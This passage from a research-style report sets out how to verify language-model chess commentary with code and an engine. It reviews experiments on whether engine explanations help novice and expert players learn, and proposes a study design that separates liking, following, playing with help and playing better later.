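Ordinary tools can check whether commentary meets the two standards that matter to a player. A language model can split the commentary into pieces and sort them, since Zheng and colleagues found that one sorted 94 percent of the pieces of chess commentary correctly. Code and an engine should then verify the pieces.

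1. Split the comment into single claims, and attach each to a position. If the claim concerns a later point in a line, play the moves first. An illegal move invalidates every claim that depends on it.

2. Test claims about the board with code. The python-chess library, which Jhamtani and colleagues used to list threats, can report where the pieces stand, which squares they attack and which moves are legal. A few more lines of code can count material or find passed pawns.

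3. Test a threat by letting the same side move again. If a comment says that Black's queen threatens a rook, skip White's turn and ask the engine whether the capture gains anything. This doesn't work if White is in check, because White can't ignore a check.

4. Test verdicts with an engine query. Search the positions after both moves for the same length of time and compare their win percentages. If the gap is below about 5 points, the comment should call the moves equally good.

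5. Test a reason by checking that it isn't also true of the alternative, then try it on nearby positions, as BinProp does with its motifs.

6. Delete any claim that fails, and mark those that no test covers as opinion. If a language model rewrites the comment afterwards, repeat the checks, because a revision can add new errors.

Four more claims from QUEEN's published example show what these tests find. QUEEN recommends moving White's queen to c2 and rejects two pawn moves, to e4 and a3:

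| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black has the bishop pair | Count both sides' bishops | True, but White also has two bishops |
| In one line, Black's bishop moves to d6 and gains time by attacking a rook | Play the line and list the squares the bishop attacks | False, because White's rooks are on a1 and f2 |
| The pawn move to e4 is inferior | Compare the engine's scores after e4 and after the queen move | QUEEN's own scores differ by 8 percentage points, so an engine should confirm them |
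| The pawn move to a3 is weaker because it doesn't address the tension in the center | Check whether the queen move addresses it | Not a valid reason, because the queen move leaves the center as it was |

The first claim would pass a simple truth check, but it suggests an advantage that Black doesn't have. A checker should therefore do every count for both sides. Short comments are also less likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true, a comment with ten independent claims is entirely correct 60 percent of the time, while one with two is correct 90 percent of the time.

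## Testing whether an explanation helps novices and experts

A comment can be accurate without making the player better at chess. The fifteen masters who judged BinProp's explanations and the twelve players who judged LLAMIA's commentary only gave their opinions of the texts. The 30 students with the puzzle book had to play moves, but they could read the text as they played.

A player may like an explanation, follow its advice, play better while reading it, or play better later without it. A study that measures one of these effects gives little evidence about the others.

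### Four outcomes that studies mix up

People's opinions of an adviser only partly predict what they do with its advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust in an AI and how often they followed its verdicts, so trust accounted for 18 percent of the variation.

Chess players often reject good advice. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to evaluate 20 positions by choosing among four scores, from −2.4 to +2.4 pawns. The players then saw another person's answers, without reasons, and could change their own. One adviser was an International Master rated 2335, who was right on 75 percent of the positions, and the other was a casual player who was right on 15 percent.

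After seeing the master's answers, the stronger half of the players improved from 41.2 to 50.8 percent correct, and the weaker half from 32.9 to 42.5 percent. If they had accepted advice whenever the adviser was more likely to be right than they were, the stronger half would have gained another 22 percentage points and the weaker half another 30. Even players who knew the advice came from the master kept their own answer in about half the cases where they disagreed with his.

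Giving a reason might persuade more people to follow advice, but this helps only if it persuades them more often when the advice is good than when it is bad. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared written explanations with charts and highlights. With written explanations, people who had no experience with AI switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7 percent of the time when it was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. For experienced users, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent. Counting only how often people followed the advice would therefore make written explanations look most effective for people with no AI experience, even though that group also followed wrong advice most often.

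Better play with help can also come from the answer rather than the explanation, since the help usually includes both. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people sort cases into categories. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without help, and 0.09 better than people who saw only the answer. This second gap was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

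In chess, the engine's move corresponds to the AI's answer, so a study that compares a move plus an explanation with no help at all will mostly measure the value of being told the move. Haag excluded studies in which people received the explanation after the task to help them learn, so the small gap doesn't rule out a larger effect on later play.

### Turning an engine's terms into a sentence

In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) tested directly whether practicing with explanations helps chess players do better later, when they play without help. They used a version of Stockfish that still had hand-written scoring rules. Its evaluation, which they call a utility function, combined more than 100 weighted terms, such as mobility, king danger and passed pawns.

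Their algorithm splits the evaluation behind a recommended move into these terms. Some terms naturally have larger values than others, so it converts each one to a common scale:

z = (value − average) / standard deviation.

The averages and standard deviations come from 120 random positions. If mobility has a value of 40 (average 30, standard deviation 20) and passed pawns have a value of 12 (average 2, standard deviation 5), their z-scores are 0.5 and 2.0, so passed pawns rank first despite their smaller value. The algorithm then puts the highest-ranked terms into ready-made sentences. If the player proposes a move from the worst third of the legal moves, it writes a warning instead.

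Das and Chernova's basic "rationale-generating algorithm" (RGA) reports Stockfish's terms, which didn't include checkmate, the thing that matters most in a won ending. They therefore made a second version, RGA+, which also reports captures, checks and forced mates and ranks them above the engine's terms.

They describe the selected terms as the ones that favor the move over its alternatives, but the published steps rank the terms for a single move without subtracting their values for any other move. If White has the same passed pawn after every move, the algorithm could still present that pawn as the reason for the chosen move. The method also needs an engine with named terms, which Stockfish no longer has. A current version of the method would have to estimate those terms another way, perhaps with probes like those that supplied GPT-4o with concepts.

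### Three days of endgames

Das and Chernova recruited 68 people who knew the rules of chess through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group practiced without help, and another saw the best move highlighted. The other two saw the highlighted move with a sentence, which came from RGA in one group and RGA+ in the other. Das and Chernova later excluded eight participants who missed a day or won every game.

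The study ran for three consecutive days, with nine short games a day. Participants played White against Stockfish. Each game started from an ending that White could win in at most four moves, and participants had ten moves to win it. They received help only in the middle three games, so the other six tested how well they played alone.

| Comparison | Points scored without help | Quality of moves without help | Belief that they had improved |
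|---|---|---|---|
| RGA+ against no help | Better | Better | Higher on all three days |
| RGA+ against highlighted move | Better | No clear difference | Higher on all three days |
| RGA+ against RGA | No clear difference | No clear difference | Higher on days 2 and 3 |
| RGA against no help | No clear difference | No clear difference | Higher on days 1 and 2 |
| RGA against highlighted move | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

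Participants who practiced with RGA+ scored more points on their own than those who had seen only the highlighted move, so the sentences probably taught them something. But RGA+ didn't clearly beat RGA, so it's unclear whether the added facts about captures, checks and mates caused the improvement.

The paper charts the average scores but doesn't state the size of the gain. Each group had about 15 people. If the analysis used one average per person, only a gap of nearly one standard deviation would have been significant. The benefit of RGA+ was therefore either large or partly due to luck, and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from RGA.

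Both measures of play are also crude. A participant who used up their allotted moves got half a point, so someone who moved pieces aimlessly in a won position scored 50 percent. Das and Chernova judged each move by its rank among the legal moves, so the third best of 21 moves scored 90 out of 100, even if only the best one wins.

Participants' sense of how much they had improved didn't match their results. On the first day, the RGA+ group already felt more improvement than the groups without sentences, though the games showed no difference. The RGA group felt more improvement than the group without help on two of the three days, but never clearly outplayed it.

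The groups' results diverged on the second and third days. Those days began with unaided games, about a day after the last help, so some of the benefit probably lasted overnight. Nobody tested the participants after the third day.

### Forks, pins and empty explanations

An explanation might help only because it makes people pause and pay attention. To test this, researchers use "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with no explanation and with "actionable" ones, which contain something the player can reuse.

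The researchers taught forks and pins. A pin is an attack on a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw a page with examples of both tactics, then had up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles, each of which required two correct moves. When a participant made a mistake in practice, the program recommended the best move. One group saw only the move, another also saw an empty reason such as "This move is the most advantageous," and the third also saw a real one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. The test came straight after practice and offered no recommendations.

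The score for a puzzle combined accuracy and speed:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds).

| Group | Practice score | Test score | Time for two correct moves at the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | 41 seconds |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 | 48 seconds |
| Actionable explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 | 30 seconds |

On the test, the group given actionable explanations did significantly better than the group given empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than the group given none. During practice, the group given empty explanations did significantly better than the group given none, although the text contained no useful information. A study with only one of these two control groups could have reached the wrong conclusion. For example, actionable explanations look clearly effective when compared only with empty ones, but some of that gap may exist because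 the empty text hurt test performance.

The score rewards fast guessing, since four moves in 15 seconds count the same as two correct moves in 30. Of the 108 people who began the practice puzzles, only 70 remained in the test analysis: 20 without explanations and 25 in each of the other groups. Shymanski and colleagues removed 44 percent of all test attempts because they were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. All three groups lost about the same share, so the filter doesn't obviously favor one of them, but an unfinished puzzle is a failure and the test should count it. Each person also contributed about three attempts to the analysis, and the paper describes no adjustment for this.

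Ninety-six people rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the program, and how well the program explained its moves. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people find empty and actionable explanations equally satisfying, but a sample this small can't establish that two groups are equal. They had also expected any explanation to be more satisfying than none, and the data didn't support this. The screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people and lowered their ratings.

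With ratings alone, the researchers would have found no difference between an explanation that names the fork and an uninformative one. Ratings can still help identify text that people find confusing or tedious, but they can't show which of two readable explanations teaches more.

### How expertise changes the effect

Most participants in both experiments were far from expert. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, used an online experiment with chess advice to examine how people's expertise affects their trust in an AI adviser. People with more expertise trusted the adviser less. Ford and Keane (2022), who review such studies in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, report that the explanations in this experiment raised trust among experts but not among non-experts.

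Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations may be overrated for people with little expertise and vital for experts. That may be true of trust, but not necessarily of learning. A beginner may trust the engine without an explanation because it obviously plays better, and still need one to learn to spot forks without its help. Explanations helped the beginners in Das and Chernova's study, but may only have made Bayer and colleagues' experts more willing to take the engine's advice.

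Experts and laypeople also seem to judge explanations differently. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) varied whether an explanation matched what the model had done and whether it agreed with what experts know. Experts' trust depended on whether the explanation agreed with their own knowledge, while laypeople's trust tended to depend on whether it matched what the model had done, though not all of the results for laypeople were significant. A strong chess player might therefore accept a familiar reason, such as control of the center, even when the engine's analysis doesn't support it.

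Ford and Keane ran an experiment with 96 English speakers, who judged whether a program had read handwritten digits correctly. Some were familiar Arabic digits, and others were from Kannada, an Indian script the participants were unlikely to know. The program explained each reading by showing three similar examples. With the unfamiliar digits, people took longer and had more trouble telling right readings from wrong ones. This shows that the same explanation is harder to use without background knowledge. The experiment doesn't show who benefits more from having an explanation, because everyone saw them.

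Guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts, an effect educational psychologists call expertise reversal. The usual explanation is that beginners need every step spelled out, while experts have to read those steps and match them to what they already know. Ford and Keane warn that some explanations may slow experts down, but they infer this from research on perception and didn't test it.

The chess evidence is only suggestive. Moves chosen for their human value helped players rated below 2000 but not those above, and on the harder test, the strongest students using the puzzle book gained least from written solutions. These results show a smaller benefit for strong players, but they don't show that the help harmed them.

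Studies of whether an explanation helps novices and experts should measure playing strength directly. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, an experiment with 529 people, treated people's familiarity with a game and their measured skill at it as separate influences on whether they follow recommendations. The distinction matters in chess too, because Shymanski and colleagues found no sign that participants who called themselves experts solved chess puzzles better than other participants.

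### One position, two texts

The rook ending from the Java tutorial shows how an explanation for a novice might differ from one for an expert. Black's king moves from f4 to g3, and the rook on d2 then mates White's king in the corner.

A novice needs to know what the move changes on the board, what to do next and how to recognize the idea elsewhere. The actionable explanations supplied the first of these, and RGA+ pointed out captures, checks and mates. Novices are also poor at rejecting bad advice, so someone should check every claim before they see it. A text for a player rated 800 could read:

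"Moving your king to g3 stops White's king from stepping out to g2 or h2, so it will be trapped when your rook gives check on d1. If White's rook blocks on e1, taking it is checkmate. If you give the check first, White's king can escape through g2 or h2. When a king is in the corner, it helps to count its free squares before you check it, and to look for a quiet move that takes them away."

An expert knows this pattern and can work out most of the reasons. The useful part is why the tempting alternative fails, with moves that the expert can verify instead of relying on a familiar phrase. In standard notation, where K is the king, R is the rook, x is a capture and + is a check, a text for a player rated 2200 could read:

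"Kg3 mates in three. The immediate Rd1+ lets the king out via g2 or h2. After Kg3, Rxe4 only delays mate: Rd1+, Re1, Rxe1."

The short text probably wouldn't help the novice, who may not see why two empty squares matter, and the long one would probably waste an expert's time in this position. In a quiet middlegame, where the reason for a move is less obvious, an expert would need more explanation. The text should then name the general rule that the engine's move seems to break and give the line that shows why the rule doesn't apply.

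### A test that separates the four outcomes

These two texts rest on inferences from different experiments, so they need a test of their own. Researchers could recruit players with established ratings, some below 1200 and others above 2000, and randomly assign the players in each range to four groups:

| Group | What players see after each practice puzzle |
|---|---|
| Best move only | The engine's move and main line |
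| Empty explanation | The same, plus "This is the strongest move in the position" |
| Novice text | The same, plus a text written for novices |
| Expert text | The same, plus a text written for experts |

Testing each text on both novices and experts can show whether the novice text hinders experts. Everyone should spend the same minimum time on the feedback screen, so that a group with more to read doesn't also get more time to study the position.

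Players first solve 12 puzzles without help, as a baseline. They then practice on 20 other puzzles that use the same four ideas, trying each one before they see the feedback. They solve 12 new puzzles without help immediately afterwards and another 12 two weeks later. The three sets of 12 should match in their ideas and difficulty, and researchers should rotate them so that each set serves equally often as the baseline, the immediate test and the delayed test.

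*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a method for choosing the puzzles. The researchers asked people general-knowledge questions before and after showing them reasons written by language models. Only 15 to 18 percent of the reasons turned a wrong answer into a right one, though the models were much weaker than today's. The researchers also wrote three kinds of new question: a rewording of the original, one with the same reasoning but the opposite answer, and one that needed similar reasoning about something else. Reasons that had helped people with the original question also helped them with the new ones, while unhelpful reasons could mislead them on the new questions.

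For the rook ending, the reworded version could be the same mate in a different corner with the pawns rearranged. The opposite version could add a white bishop that guards d1, so that the check loses the rook. A player who has only learned to like quiet king moves will fail this version. The puzzle that tests similar reasoning could be a middlegame in which a quiet queen move takes away the king's last free squares. Four ideas with three puzzles each make a set of 12.

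Each of the four outcomes needs its own measurement:

- **Liking:** Players rate the feedback after practice.
- **Playing better with help:** During practice, players continue from the recommended move against a human model, with the feedback still on the screen. Researchers record the average loss in expected score per move.
- **Playing better later:** Researchers record the same loss in the two tests without help and compare it with the baseline. An unfinished puzzle counts as a failure, and time is a separate result.
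- **Following:** After the delayed test, players choose a move, see a recommendation with an explanation and choose again. A third of the recommendations are wrong. The result is how much more often players switch to good advice than to bad, and the researchers reveal the wrong ones at the end.

The most important comparison is between the explanation groups and the best-move-only group two weeks later. If novices given the novice text do better than novices in both control groups, the text has probably taught them something they can use. If novices given the empty explanation do equally well, the benefit probably comes from pausing or paying attention. If the novice text helps only during practice, it works as a hint. If experts do worse with the novice text than with the move alone, the longer guidance has hindered them.

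Smaller effects take more players to detect. Each group needs about 63 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If the true difference is only 0.09 standard deviations, as in Haag's average, each group needs about 1,900. Adjusting for players' baseline scores roughly halves both numbers if those scores correlate at 0.7 with later ones. Testing whether a text helps novices more than experts takes twice as many people per group as detecting an effect of the same size within one rating range. Few researchers could recruit that many players rated above 2000, so a test with experts could realistically detect only a large benefit or harm.
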